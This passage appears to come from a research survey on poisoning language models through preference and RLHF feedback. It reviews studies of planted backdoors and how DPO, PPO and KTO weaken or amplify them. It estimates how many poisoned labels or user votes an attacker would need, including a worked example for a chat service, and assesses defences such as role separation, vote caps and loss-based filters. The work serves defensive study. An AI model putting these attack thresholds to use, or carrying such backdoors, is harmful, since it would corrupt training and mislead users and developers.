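The backdoor loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{bd}}$ is low when the model reliably does what the attacker wants in response to the trigger. $G_{\mathrm{bd}}$ is the gradient of that loss, $G_{\mathrm{cl}}$ is the gradient of the loss on clean data, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\theta'$ stands for the updated weights. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, their product is negative, so clean training raises the backdoor loss and weakens the backdoor. If they are unrelated, the product is close to zero and the backdoor stays as it was.

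Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests plausibly works against a backdoor that makes it obey them, because both affect whether it refuses or complies. Teaching it to be polite and harmless in conversation has little to do with whether it runs a particular command when a certain file path appears. Nobody has measured the gradients for these two cases, so this step is also an inference.

### How well the explanation fits

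Three of the studies are easy to compare because they all ran DPO on safety preferences from Bai and colleagues' collection. The table shows what each attacker planted alongside what those preferences train a model to do.

| Planted behaviour | Do the safety preferences oppose it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying harmful requests (Sanderson and colleagues) | yes | near zero after DPO |
| Obeying harmful requests (Zhang and colleagues) | yes | no measurable effect on safety |
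| Writing gibberish (Zhang and colleagues) | not directly | survived |
| Repeating the prompt (Zhang and colleagues) | not directly | survived |
| Favouring a product or false fact (Zhang and colleagues) | not directly | survived |
| Running the attacker's program (Hu and colleagues) | not directly | 48.7% before DPO, 48.3% after |

The four attacks by Zhang and colleagues are the most useful comparison because they differed only in the planted behaviour, with the same models, poison rate and later training. Only one behaviour disappeared, the one that safety data trains against. It was also the hardest to learn, which could explain the result equally well.

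The agents in the study by Hu and colleagues provide a separate check on this explanation. Their DPO stage contained only pairs about safety in conversation and, as expected, did not remove the planted command. The verifiable-reward stage did involve shell commands, with 16 answers per task in each of ten passes over 200 tasks, or about 32,000 answers. On similar prompts without the trigger, the poisoned agents wrote the attacker's command in 0.0% of samples, so the reward probably had almost nothing to penalise.

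The explanation also doesn't fully account for this stage. If training on refusals can spread to prompts with a trigger, training on correct shell commands might be expected to spread too, but it didn't. Perhaps an update that favors some reasonable commands over others has little effect on a command that the policy never produces on ordinary tasks. In experiments by Zhan and colleagues, SFT, which directly raises the probability of the right action, greatly weakened the coding backdoor even though its clean data did not contain the trigger.

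The amount of training could also explain part of the difference. Hu and colleagues applied DPO for about 220 updates, with a fifth of Sanderson and colleagues' learning rate and a stronger pull towards the reference model. Longer or more forceful training on the same pairs might have weakened the command's effect as well.

A backdoor's survival also depends on its strength. Zhan and colleagues made versions of one backdoored model that differed mainly in how probable the attacker's command was after the trigger. After the same clean SFT, attacks succeeded 23% of the time on the weakest versions and up to 95% on the strongest. An attacker who prepares for later training can exploit this. When the researchers refined the 7-billion-parameter model before handing it over, using no data from the developer, 74% of attacks still worked after SFT and 76% after reinforcement learning, compared with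 20% at both stages for the ordinary backdoor.

Coverage can't be the whole explanation, because the planted behaviour and the clean training were the same in all these versions, yet the backdoor ranged from mostly removed to almost untouched. The backdoor that clean feedback removed came from at most 180 examples, while those that survived in *Sleeper Agents* and in the shell agents came from much more poison. Nobody has yet planted a harmful-compliance backdoor and a shell-command backdoor of equal strength in one model and then trained it on the same feedback.

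Some poison would be difficult to cover with preference data, even for a developer who tried. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on 1,000 worked solutions, ten of which had altered reasoning but correct final answers. The model then recommended a nonexistent textbook in about 79% of its answers when asked about chemistry study materials, and in none of its answers on other topics. A program that checks only final answers would have passed all ten altered examples, and safety preference data is unlikely to include questions about chemistry textbooks. Fine-tuning also improved the model's mathematics and science scores, which would encourage developers to use the data.

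### When the reward favours the backdoor

The policy gradient can also strengthen a planted behaviour. If the behaviour scores better than the policy's other answers, its advantage is positive and each update makes it more common.

Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, showed that clean reinforcement learning can strengthen a backdoor planted earlier in Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5. They poisoned the SFT data to teach each model to call an external tool controlled by the attacker. After SFT, the attack success rate was only 0% to 0.2%. But the tool always returned correct answers, so calling it earned more reward than working on the problem. After clean reinforcement learning, the rate rose to 40% to 98% on inputs like those in training and 13% to 30% on a separate test.

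The attacker changed nothing in the reinforcement learning data, the reward or the training method. A behaviour that appears in 0.2% of answers would still turn up about 64 times in 32,000 samples, and each time it would score above average. As the behaviour becomes more common, the updates reinforcing it grow stronger.

The attacker could also influence the model through the tool, whose responses during training could instil lasting biases, such as a preference for a brand. These biases affected the model even when it did not call the tool. Ordinary safety filters did not flag the attack. Lai and colleagues also used language models as auditors, but these reached a precision of only 4.5%, so more than nine in ten of their alarms were false.

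The reward in these experiments came from doing agent tasks well, not from human preferences. A reward model that scores correct answers higher would probably create the same incentive, since people who judge an answer by its quality have no reason to penalise the call that produced it. The result resembles alignment tampering, in which a bias spreads because it accompanies good answers. Here an attacker deliberately links the behaviour to good answers, and the process can start even when the behaviour is too rare for most tests to detect.

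### Poison in the feedback as well

A developer who uses RLHF to remove poison from a model needs the feedback to be free of poison too. Sanderson and colleagues tested what happens when it isn't by adding the trigger from the SFT poison to some of the preference pairs and swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs. The table gives the results for DPO on the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

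| Refusal examples poisoned in SFT | Preference pairs poisoned in DPO | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| up to 4% | none | 0% |
| none | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |

When the SFT data contained about 22 poisoned examples, few enough that clean DPO would have removed their effect, poisoning 1% of the pairs was enough for the attack to succeed completely. The researchers conclude that splitting a fixed poisoning budget between the two stages works better than using it all in one. However, the difference between 92.8% and 100% is modest. The budget also adds percentages of two different datasets, so equal totals do not mean equal numbers of poisoned examples.

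Poisoned SFT data had almost no effect after PPO with a clean reward model, and corrupting 5% of the reward model's pairs had almost no effect on a model with clean SFT data. Combining the two produced a strong backdoor in the larger models, but the 1.7-billion-parameter model resisted even with 10% of the pairs corrupted.

The policy gradient may explain this, although the paper doesn't give this explanation. A corrupted reward model can reward harmful compliance only if the policy sometimes complies. A policy trained on clean SFT data nearly always refuses, so the reward model has little to reinforce. Poisoned SFT data makes the policy comply when it sees the trigger, and the corrupted reward then maintains that behaviour.

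Sanderson and colleagues call the reassuring result of testing each stage separately the "single-attacker illusion". A developer might show that clean feedback removes the SFT poison and that a corrupted reward model does nothing by itself, then wrongly conclude that the whole process is safe. To exploit this, an attacker needs access to both datasets or has to work with someone who has it. When the researchers gave the two stages different triggers, as unconnected attackers would, the DPO poison had a much larger effect than the SFT poison. With PPO, both triggers had negligible effects at most.

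They also conclude that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor without eliminating it, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. In the two-stage experiments, the feedback that would have removed the backdoor was poisoned from the start, so the backdoor survived rather than disappearing and then returning.

A three-stage experiment comes closer to testing whether a removed backdoor can return. The researchers poisoned the SFT data of two 8-billion-parameter models, ran DPO on clean data, and then ran PPO using a reward model with 5% of its training pairs corrupted. This did not bring the backdoor back. When they poisoned the DPO pairs instead of the SFT data, the backdoor lasted through PPO.

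## How much poisoned feedback it takes to change a model

The best-known test of poisoned feedback simulates a dishonest annotator who writes harmful prompts, adds a secret trigger to each, and labels the more harmful of two answers as the better one. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) tested whether this could plant a backdoor that lets anyone who knows the trigger get the finished model to comply with any harmful request. Rando and Tramèr took the harmlessness part of Bai and colleagues' preference data, about 42,500 pairs, then added a trigger and swapped the labels in a random share of them. They trained reward models and policies from the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2.

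Poisoning just 0.5% of the pairs, or 212 labels, cut the reward models' accuracy at picking the less harmful answer from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present, averaged over the two model sizes. Without the trigger, accuracy stayed between 73% and 77% at every poison rate, so an ordinary accuracy check would not have revealed the poisoning.

| Pairs poisoned | 7B reward model, with trigger | 13B reward model, with trigger |
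|---|---|---|
| none | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 42.3% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| 5% | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 27.2% | 28.4% |

A reward model with 44% accuracy is not far from guessing. If the smaller model reversed every judgement, it would score about 27%, which is 100% minus its normal accuracy. Poisoning 5% of the pairs brings it close to that level, so doubling the share to 10% could not lower its accuracy much further.

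Changing the policies took much more poisoned feedback. Rando and Tramèr trained both sizes of policy against the 7-billion-parameter reward models, then used a clean reward model to compare their answers to 224 test prompts with and without the trigger. After one pass of PPO, the backdoor appeared only when they poisoned at least 5% of the pairs, or about 2,100 labels. It was stronger at 10%, and the larger policy was no more resistant than the smaller one.

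Rando and Tramèr think poisoning 5% of the feedback might be impractical for a real attacker, but that depends on how many people label the data. In a team of about 40 labellers, the size of Ouyang et al.'s, two people produce about 5% of the labels.

### Why PPO resists

The attacker in this experiment has little influence over the PPO stage. The policy generates the answers and the reward model scores them, so the attacker can't supply or label harmful answers. The only part of the attacker's data that is reused is the prompts, because Rando and Tramèr assume that the developer trains the reward model and runs PPO on the same prompts. If the developer used new prompts for PPO, the trigger would presumably not appear in this stage.

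The policy learns the backdoor only if it sometimes complies with a triggered request and the reward model then scores that answer above a refusal. A low poison rate makes both less likely. Suppose the policy complies with 5% of triggered requests and writes one answer to each prompt. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, there are 212 triggered prompts and about 11 harmful answers. At this rate, the 7-billion-parameter reward model scores the harmful answer higher in only 57.5% of pairs, so it would encourage about six of the 11 and discourage the rest. With 5% poisoned, it would encourage about 76 of roughly 106 harmful answers and discourage the other 30.

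The surplus of encouraged answers over discouraged ones rises from fewer than two to about 46. On this crude arithmetic, ten times the poison produces nearly thirty times the surplus, which would explain why the backdoor seems to appear suddenly. The 5% compliance rate is invented, but two of the paper's other results fit the explanation. A poison rate of 3% was enough when PPO made two passes over the prompts, and also when the attacker concentrated on one harmful topic. Both give the policy more training on the behaviour the attacker wants.

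Honest annotators often disagree, so RLHF must already tolerate a lot of noise to work with human labels at all. Rando and Tramèr suggest this as another reason it resists poisoned feedback.

The threshold might be higher for an attacker who can poison only the feedback. For simplicity, Rando and Tramèr left the poisoned answers in the SFT data too, so the policy had already trained on examples of compliance. They say the attack also works with clean SFT data, but they measured the 5% threshold with the poisoned answers included.

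PPO is hard to poison, but when an attack succeeds, its effects generalize widely. Rando and Tramèr found that the trigger worked on unfamiliar prompts and topics after PPO, but not when they trained models on the same poisoned data using only SFT. Developers use RLHF because it extends a limited set of judgements to new requests, and here it also extended the attacker's judgements.

### Behaviour the model already shows

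If PPO can reward only what the policy writes, an attacker should find it easier to strengthen an existing behavior than to create a new one. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives some support for this. Its attack, RankPoison, swaps labels to make a model's answers longer, which would cost users more because many services charge by the token. The SFT data is clean and the prompts contain nothing suspicious.

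Flipping 5% of the labels raised the average answer length of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model from 63 to 86 tokens after PPO. The poisoned model gave a longer answer than the clean one on 73% of prompts. The share of harmful answers rose only from 7.4% to 9.9%, so safety tests might not have revealed the attack. The same method, aimed at exclamation marks instead of length, raised their frequency from 1.7% to 76.3%. Every model writes some answers that are longer or have more exclamation marks than others, so PPO could reward those answers from the start.

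An attacker using RankPoison needs to see the entire preference dataset to choose which labels to flip. When Wang's team instead flipped labels at random among pairs whose preferred answer was shorter, the poisoned model wrote the longer answer on only 57% of prompts, and its harmfulness rose to 13.7%.

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who adds pairs to a public dataset, writing both the answers and the labels. The goal was to make a model mention a particular company, organisation or group favourably or unfavourably, without any trigger. They added 3,500 pairs to one dataset (about 1% of its size) and 2,000 to another (4.6%). They then trained an 11-billion-parameter model for three rounds on the best of 32 answers, as chosen by the poisoned reward model.

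The experiments tested 24 attacks, covering every combination of six targets, two sentiments and two datasets. An attack counted as successful if it made the wanted mentions more common and they reached at least 10% of answers, and 18 attacks did so. Ten of the 12 attacks with a favourable message put the target into at least 95% of answers, even where it was irrelevant to the question. An attack that conspicuous would soon be caught in a real product. Unfavourable messages were harder to plant, and in five of those attacks the rate never exceeded 3%.

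These attackers also poisoned the SFT data, which trained the model to mention the target. Every attack succeeded when the model mentioned the target in more than 5.3% of its samples after SFT. Baumgärtner and colleagues conclude that an attacker who could influence only the reward model would probably need a target that the clean model already mentions about that often, such as a very common name.

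### What changes under DPO

DPO trains the policy directly on the attacker's pairs, so the policy doesn't have to produce a harmful answer by chance before training can make that answer more likely.

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, report that poisoning 0.5% of the data is enough for DPO, compared with at least 4% for PPO. They used the same 42,500 pairs as Rando and Tramèr and a similar backdoor, on three models of about 7 billion parameters each. The two percentages are not fully comparable, because the 0.5% attack picks the pairs with the most influence on training instead of choosing them at random. To find those pairs, the attacker needs the clean dataset and a model trained on it.

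The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B. GPT-4 rated answers to triggered prompts on a scale from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance). An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Pairs poisoned | Random pairs, 2 epochs | Chosen pairs, 2 epochs | Random pairs, 5 epochs | Chosen pairs, 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.99 | 1.79 | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 1.99 | 2.09 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
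| 1% | 1.98 | 2.50 | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 2.45 | 4.18 | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 3.98 | 2.93 | 4.32 |

After five epochs, poisoning a carefully chosen 0.5% of the pairs did as much harm as poisoning a random 4%. After two epochs, the 0.5% attack did almost nothing. On the other two models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, it had a clear effect but a smaller one than the random 4%. DPO is therefore easier to poison for an attacker who knows the data and the model well, though perhaps only if the developer trains for long enough.

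When the poisoned pairs were chosen at random, attacks on PPO and DPO both needed to poison about 4% to 5% of the feedback. Pathmanathan and colleagues also compared the two methods at 10% and found similar results. So removing the reward model mainly helps attackers who choose their pairs well. In PPO, a well-chosen pair improves the attack on the reward model, but the policy then writes different answers, which dilutes the advantage. This dilution doesn't happen in DPO, because the policy trains on the selected pairs themselves.

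The best pairs to poison also depend on the model. The most influential 0.5% of pairs for Mistral and for Gemma overlapped by 22%, while Llama 2's had almost no overlap with either. An attacker who can't see the developer's model could use another as a stand-in, but would often choose the wrong pairs.

The trigger makes a much larger difference than the training method. When Pathmanathan and colleagues swapped labels without adding a trigger, to make the model more harmful for everyone, they needed to poison 25% of the data using chosen pairs to match the effect of poisoning 50% at random. Without a trigger, the swapped labels contradict honest labels on the same kind of request, which doesn't happen with a trigger because honest annotators haven't labeled any prompts that contain it.

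### Uneven results with DPO

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) applied one DPO attack to 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The attacker edits 3% of the preference pairs so that, when the prompt contains a trigger, the preferred answer mentions a certain brand or political subject. On average across four such targets, the trigger raised the frequency of mentions by less than 1 percentage point in the most resistant model and by 82 points in the most vulnerable.

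Larger models were not consistently more resistant. The increase was 67 points for Llama 2 7B but 12 for the 13-billion-parameter version, while in the Qwen 2.5 family it was 31 points at 7 billion parameters and 78 at 14 billion. The effect also depended on the target. On Llama 2 7B, the attack added 4 points to mentions of Tesla and 96 to mentions of Trump. Fu and colleagues also report a log-linear relationship between the poison rate and the effect, and conclude that even a small amount of poison can change a model's behaviour dramatically. If this relationship holds, there may be no sharp threshold below which preference data is safe.

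A more recent test used more poisoned data but had a much weaker effect. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tried to make models express a negative view of AI whenever a prompt was about AI, even if the user had not asked for an opinion. They poisoned 10% of the preference pairs and ran one epoch of DPO. On new prompts about AI, the negative view appeared in 30% of answers from Pythia-2.8B and 7% from Qwen2.5-7B, up from 1% for both.

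Both models had learned the attacker's preference almost perfectly. Pythia gave the poisoned answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 6.5% of the poisoned pairs before training and 98.7% after. For Qwen, the share rose from 1.3% to 99.6%. But DPO rewards only the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities, so a model can learn this preference and still be unlikely to write the poisoned answer. Suppose training moves the poisoned answer's log-probability from −120 to −118 and the rejected answer's from −100 to −140. The model now strongly prefers the poisoned answer of the two, but it is still far more likely to write a third answer that appears in no pair and has a log-probability of −90.

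Wu and colleagues offer the same kind of explanation, more tentatively. They also poisoned SFT data for other tasks, at rates of 2% to 10%, and achieved success rates of 82% to 100%. They ran each experiment once, so the gap between 30% and 7% may be partly due to chance.

Qwen2.5-7B resisted 10% poison here, but 3% was enough to change it in *PoisonBench*. The attacks differ in at least two ways that could explain this. *PoisonBench* used a fixed phrase as the trigger, while the trigger here was a topic, which can be worded in many ways. *PoisonBench* also only inserted a name into the answer, which is a smaller change than giving the whole answer a negative slant.

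### A user with only prompts and votes

An ordinary user of a chat service has less control than any of these attackers, since the model writes every answer. In the voting attack by Hillel and colleagues, 200 hostile ratings among 2,000 raised the rate at which Zephyr-7B chose a false claim about an invented animal from 5% to as much as 65%. A weaker version, whose prompts left out the question the false claim was meant to answer, reached 51%.

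Each test question had only two options, so a model that could no longer tell them apart would score about 50%. The weaker attack removed the model's preference for the true answer without clearly instilling a false belief. Even 65% is only a modest preference for the false answer, though it is far above 5%.

The attacker must first get the model to produce the false answer often enough to vote for it, which was not difficult. Zephyr gave the false answer in 68% of samples and Qwen 2.5 7B in 47%. Hillel and colleagues also tried the prompts on GPT-5, a much stronger model, which gave the false answer 43% of the time. They didn't train GPT-5 on the votes, so this shows only that the first step works on a commercial model.

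Hillel's team also measured the effect of the same amount of poison when the attacker can write the training examples directly. Zephyr then chose the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice trials and stated it in 93% of open-ended answers. When the attacker could only vote, the same poison rate had no such effect on open-ended answers, so nearly all of the effect there came from the attacker's control over the text.

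Poisoned votes raised the share of open-ended solutions containing insecure code to 60%, presumably because Zephyr could already write such code. RankPoison's success in changing answer length fits this explanation.

These results come from KTO. The attack was much weaker under DPO, where the model chose the false claim only 11% of the time.

### Whether the share or the number matters

Researchers usually report poisoned feedback as a share of the data. *GREAT* (2025) puts the amount needed in earlier attacks at 1% to 5%, and *SAFER* (2025) cites methods that need to flip only 0.3% of the labels, which they select carefully. But Souly and colleagues found that a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough in pretraining and SFT. If the same is true of feedback, a larger dataset gives no protection.

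Hillel and colleagues tested this by varying the number of hostile and ordinary ratings separately. They planted false financial news and again used a two-option test. Zephyr chose the false headline 34% of the time with no hostile ratings, 81% with 200 hostile ratings in a dataset of 2,000, and 73% with 100 hostile ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones. Halving the number of hostile ratings and cutting their share about tenfold therefore lowered the rate by only 8 points. They conclude that the number of hostile ratings matters most, and suggest that ordinary feedback does little to cancel the attack because it is mostly about other things.

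This case is easier than most because the model already accepted false headlines, at a starting rate of 34%. The result covers only multiple-choice questions.

Rando and Tramèr reached the opposite conclusion, on weaker evidence. Two passes of PPO over data with 3% poison train the policy on triggered prompts about 2,550 times, compared with about 2,130 times for one pass at 5%. The backdoor was still weaker at 3%, so they suggest that the share of poisoned examples matters more than the number. However, the reward model was also less thoroughly corrupted at 3%, which could explain the difference by itself. All their experiments used a dataset of the same size, so the share and the number of poisoned examples always rose together.

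The Bradley–Terry loss suggests how both conclusions could be right. Suppose $n_h$ honest labels prefer a true answer to a false one and $n_p$ poisoned labels prefer the false answer. If $\Delta$ is the gap between their scores, the total loss is

$$-n_h \log \sigma(\Delta) - n_p \log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

and it is smallest when

$$\sigma(\Delta) = \frac{n_h}{n_h + n_p}, \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{n_h}{n_p}$$

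The result depends only on the ratio of honest to poisoned labels. With 10,000 honest labels and 100 false ones about the same comparison, the true answer keeps a lead of $\log 100$, or about 4.6, and the attack fails. If no honest label concerns this comparison, $n_h$ is zero, and only the length of training and any penalty on large changes limit how far the gap can move in the attacker's favour. A hundred false labels may then be enough, even if the dataset contains millions of ratings on other subjects.

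An attacker's influence therefore depends on their share of the labels on a given question, not their share of all labels. A trigger, an invented animal or a strange headline gives the attacker a question that nobody else is labeling. An attacker who wants to make a model more harmful in general has to compete with other people's labels, which would explain why Pathmanathan and colleagues needed to poison at least a quarter of the data to do it. In real models, training on one question also affects answers to others, so questions are never fully separate, and KTO uses a different loss. The argument is a guide to the general pattern and can't be used to predict particular figures.

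A theoretical result points the same way. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, prove a lower bound on the number of labels an attacker must flip to make DPO produce a chosen policy exactly. For a simplified class of policies, flipping one label shifts the gradient of the loss by a fixed amount, never larger than $2\beta$. The number of flips must therefore be at least

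$$\frac{\lVert g^\dagger \rVert}{2\beta}$$

where $g^\dagger$ is the gradient of the clean loss at the attacker's chosen policy. It measures how strongly the honest data pulls away from that policy. The loss is a sum over all the pairs, so the pull grows as honest pairs that oppose the attacker accumulate, while pairs on unrelated matters should add little. The same paper cites a 2025 proof by Nika and colleagues that an attacker who adds pairs, instead of flipping existing labels, needs a number proportional to the size of the original dataset. These results concern forcing a model into one complete policy, which is a much more ambitious goal than planting a single claim.

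### A service with ten million votes

Suppose a chat service trains on ten million votes. If an attack's success depends on the share of votes that are false, a 5% attack takes 500,000 false votes. An attacker could cast that many with, for example, 1,000 accounts each voting 20 times a day for 25 days. Even the 0.5% that Pathmanathan and colleagues report would mean 50,000 votes, and that figure depends on choosing the most influential pairs, which users can't do because they can't see the dataset.

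If the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned votes rather than their share of the total, 100 might be enough, and one account could cast them in five days. This estimate extrapolates far beyond Hillel and colleagues' largest test, which had about 10,000 ordinary ratings, a thousandth of this service's votes. It also assumes that the service trains on the votes directly. If the service used them to train a reward model and then ran PPO, the policy would have to produce the false claim on its own before training could reward it.

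Services may also train on only a sample of their votes. If this service picked 1% at random, about one of the attacker's 100 votes would be used, and the attacker would need to cast 10,000 to get 100 into training. Sampling therefore multiplies the votes needed by a hundred if the attack requires a fixed number in training, but an attack that requires 5% of the votes would still take 500,000.

If the effect of poisoned feedback depends on the ratio of false to honest votes on each question, the number of false votes an attacker needs varies by subject. Suppose 20,000 of the service's ten million votes concern a well-known company's safety record. An attacker would need about 20,000 false votes to cancel them, but only about 40 for an obscure product that has attracted 40 honest votes. The service's total doesn't affect either figure. The subjects that take the fewest false votes to change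 are also those on which the developer has the least feedback for noticing a change.

None of the models in these experiments had more than 32 billion parameters. The attacks' goals differ too much to compare their poison rates directly. In the table, "pp" stands for percentage points.

| Study | Attacker | Training method | Model size | Poison rate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | annotator who writes prompts and labels | PPO | 7B and 13B | 0.5% | reward model corrupted |
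| Rando and Tramèr | same | PPO | 7B and 13B | 5% | backdoor reaches the policy |
| Wang and colleagues | labeller who can see the whole dataset | PPO | 7B | 5% | longer answers on 73% of prompts |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | supplier of preference pairs, also used in SFT | best of 32 | 11B | 1% and 4.6% | 18 of 24 attacks succeed |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | someone with the clean data and a model trained on it | DPO | 7B | 0.5% | harmful answers with the trigger |
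| Pathmanathan and colleagues | someone who poisons random pairs | DPO | 7B | 4–5% | harmful answers with the trigger |
| Fu and colleagues | supplier who edits preference pairs | DPO | 0.5B to 32B | 3% | wanted mentions up by 1 to 82 pp |
| Wu and colleagues | supplier of preference pairs | DPO | 2.8B and 7B | 10% | wanted opinion in 30% and 7% of answers |
| Hillel and colleagues | user with prompts and votes | KTO | 7B | 10% | false claim chosen 51–65% of the time, from 5%; insecure code in 60% of solutions |
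| Hillel and colleagues | same | KTO | 7B | about 1% (100 votes) | false headline chosen 73% of the time, from 34% |
| Hillel and colleagues | same | DPO | 7B | 10% | false claim chosen 11% of the time |

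## Ways to protect feedback data and their limits

Poisoning feedback is easiest for an attacker who controls the prompt, the answers and all the labels for one question. Some defences divide that control before training starts. Others search the finished dataset for bad pairs, change the loss so that false labels have less effect, or correct the reward for a trait the developer doesn't want.

### Dividing up control

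In Rando and Tramèr's attack, a dishonest annotator puts a trigger into prompts and then labels the answers to them. A company can weaken this attack by sending each prompt to a randomly chosen annotator for labelling. An attacker who does 5% of the work can still write prompts with the trigger, but will label only about 5% of them. Honest annotators label the rest and prefer the less harmful answer, so honest labels outnumber false ones by about 19 to 1. Most of this data would teach the model to refuse when a prompt contains the trigger.

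Separating prompt writing from labelling does much less against an attacker who doesn't need to write prompts. In a variant of RankPoison, Wang and colleagues flipped labels only on questions that opened with a particular common word. The poisoned model then gave a longer answer than the clean one on 70% of questions with that opening and 54% of the others. The attacker chose which pairs to flip from the whole dataset, so showing labellers only their own work also helps. Chat services can't easily separate the two roles, because the person who asked a question is often the best judge of whether the answer helped.

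A cap on the votes that any one account contributes to training forces an attacker to use more accounts. With a cap of five, an attack that needs 100 votes takes 20 accounts instead of one, and an attack that needs 500,000 takes 100,000 accounts. The protection depends on how well the developer can check that the accounts belong to different people, and the cap also discards any votes above the limit from honest heavy users.

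If developers record who supplied each prompt, answer and label, they can delete everything from a source they catch being dishonest and train again. The records alone do not prevent attacks. Filters based on a user's whole history also need these records, but in the chatbot-troll experiments these filters failed against subtle attackers.

These arguments are based on how the attacks work, not on test results. Baumgärtner and colleagues did test one way of dividing control, though only in simulation. They simulated an attacker who could reach the SFT data but not the reward model's data by having a clean reward model choose among the poisoned models' answers. After SFT or the first round of training, the clean model picked few answers that mentioned the attacker's target, even though such answers were available. It selected more of them only when most of the candidates mentioned the target.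 The researchers recommend getting the reward model's data from a trusted source, or at least from a different source than the SFT data.

They did not retrain the policy on the clean model's choices, so the test doesn't show what the full process would have produced. The clean model also scored the poisoned answer higher than the one people had preferred in 65% of comparisons on one dataset and 22% on the other, perhaps because a capable language model had written the poisoned answers. The attacks generally needed a reward model that scored the poisoned answer higher at least 83% of the time, so using separate data leaves a margin below that threshold, but an attacker who writes better answers could narrow it.

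The main drawback is the need for a second dataset. Separate sources would also make Sanderson and colleagues' two-stage attack harder, unless both sources get their data from the same supplier.

### Searching for bad pairs

The simplest filter drops the pairs with the highest loss in reward model training, on the theory that false labels are harder to fit. Wang and colleagues tried this against RankPoison by removing the top 5% of pairs.

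| | Clean data | Poisoned | Poisoned, then filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 63 | 86 | 77 |
| Answers longer than the clean model's | – | 73.1% | 65.3% |
| Harmful answers | 7.4% | 9.9% | 12.0% |

The filter undid about two-fifths of the added length but left the model more harmful than the attack had made it.

RankPoison is hard to filter out because it flips the labels of pairs whose two answers a clean reward model scores almost equally. If the scores differ by 0.2, a correct label has a loss of 0.60 and a flipped one 0.80. If an honest labeller disagrees with the reward model about a pair whose scores differ by 2, the loss is 2.13, so a filter that removes high-loss labels would remove that label first. Honest disagreements are common, and some probably contain information about safety that the reward model lacks.

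A trigger should make loss-based filtering even weaker. Once the reward model has learned to reverse its rankings when the trigger appears, it fits the false labels well, so their loss is low.

*SAFER* looks inside the reward model instead of at its loss. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the reward model's internal activity as thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. The method looks for features that differ most between preferred and rejected answers, then asks GPT-4o which of these concern safety. This left 32 features out of 16,384. Each preference pair then gets a score:

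$$\mathrm{score} = \frac{\Phi(y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\Phi(y_l)}{|y_l|}$$

Here $\Phi$ is the total activity of features associated with safe answers minus the total activity of features associated with unsafe ones, and $|y|$ is the length of the answer. A low score suggests that the label favours the less safe answer. The researchers removed the lowest-scoring pairs from a set of about 102,000, retrained two reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and measured how well the models judged safety on a standard benchmark.

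| Pairs removed | 1B, SAFER | 1B, random | 3B, SAFER | 3B, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 92.3 | 92.3 | 94.9 | 94.9 |
| 2% | 93.1 | 92.6 | 95.4 | 94.6 |
| 4% | 94.2 | 93.0 | 96.5 | 94.3 |
| 10% | 93.4 | 91.2 | 95.8 | 94.1 |

Removing 4% of the pairs worked best, and scores on general chat also rose slightly. The gains were small, and random removal moved the 1-billion-parameter model's score by up to about a point. The data contained ordinary labelling noise but no planted poison, and the researchers did not train a policy on the improved rewards. Flipped safety labels should score low, so the method might well catch them. It would probably miss a planted brand preference, because the 32 features concern only safety.

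The same ranking also helps an attacker. When the researchers flipped the 5% of labels that contributed most to safety, the larger model's safety score fell from 94.9 to 75.1, but its chat score did not fall.

Bhalla and colleagues use similar features to audit a dataset without deciding beforehand what to look for. They group related features and test which groups are more active in preferred answers than in rejected ones. On the Dolci data, these differences accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much each group changed after DPO. They also found pairs that taught the model to comply with unsafe requests.

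Predictions about particular kinds of prompt were less accurate, accounting for 58% of the variation. Many of these kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data. A set of poisoned examples with a trigger would look like one of these small groups, so this kind of audit is least reliable against a careful attacker.

A filter also has to remove nearly all the tampered pairs. Hahm and colleagues mixed ordinary preference data with pairs in which only the preferred answer contained their keyword. When these pairs made up 5% of the mixture, selecting answers with the resulting reward model spread the keyword about as much as using a reward model trained on the fully tampered dataset.

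### Losses that allow for false labels

A developer who can't find the false labels can estimate how common they are and adjust the loss. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that chance flips each label with the same known probability $\varepsilon$, which is below one half. Their loss is

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}_\varepsilon = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

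where $\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l)$ is the ordinary DPO loss for the pair as labelled and $\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)$ is the loss with the label reversed.

Suppose one label in ten is false, so $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and the policy currently gives the better answer a 73% chance of being preferred.

| Label | Share of labels | DPO loss | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Flipped | 10% | 1.31 | 1.44 |
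| Average | | 0.41 | 0.31 |

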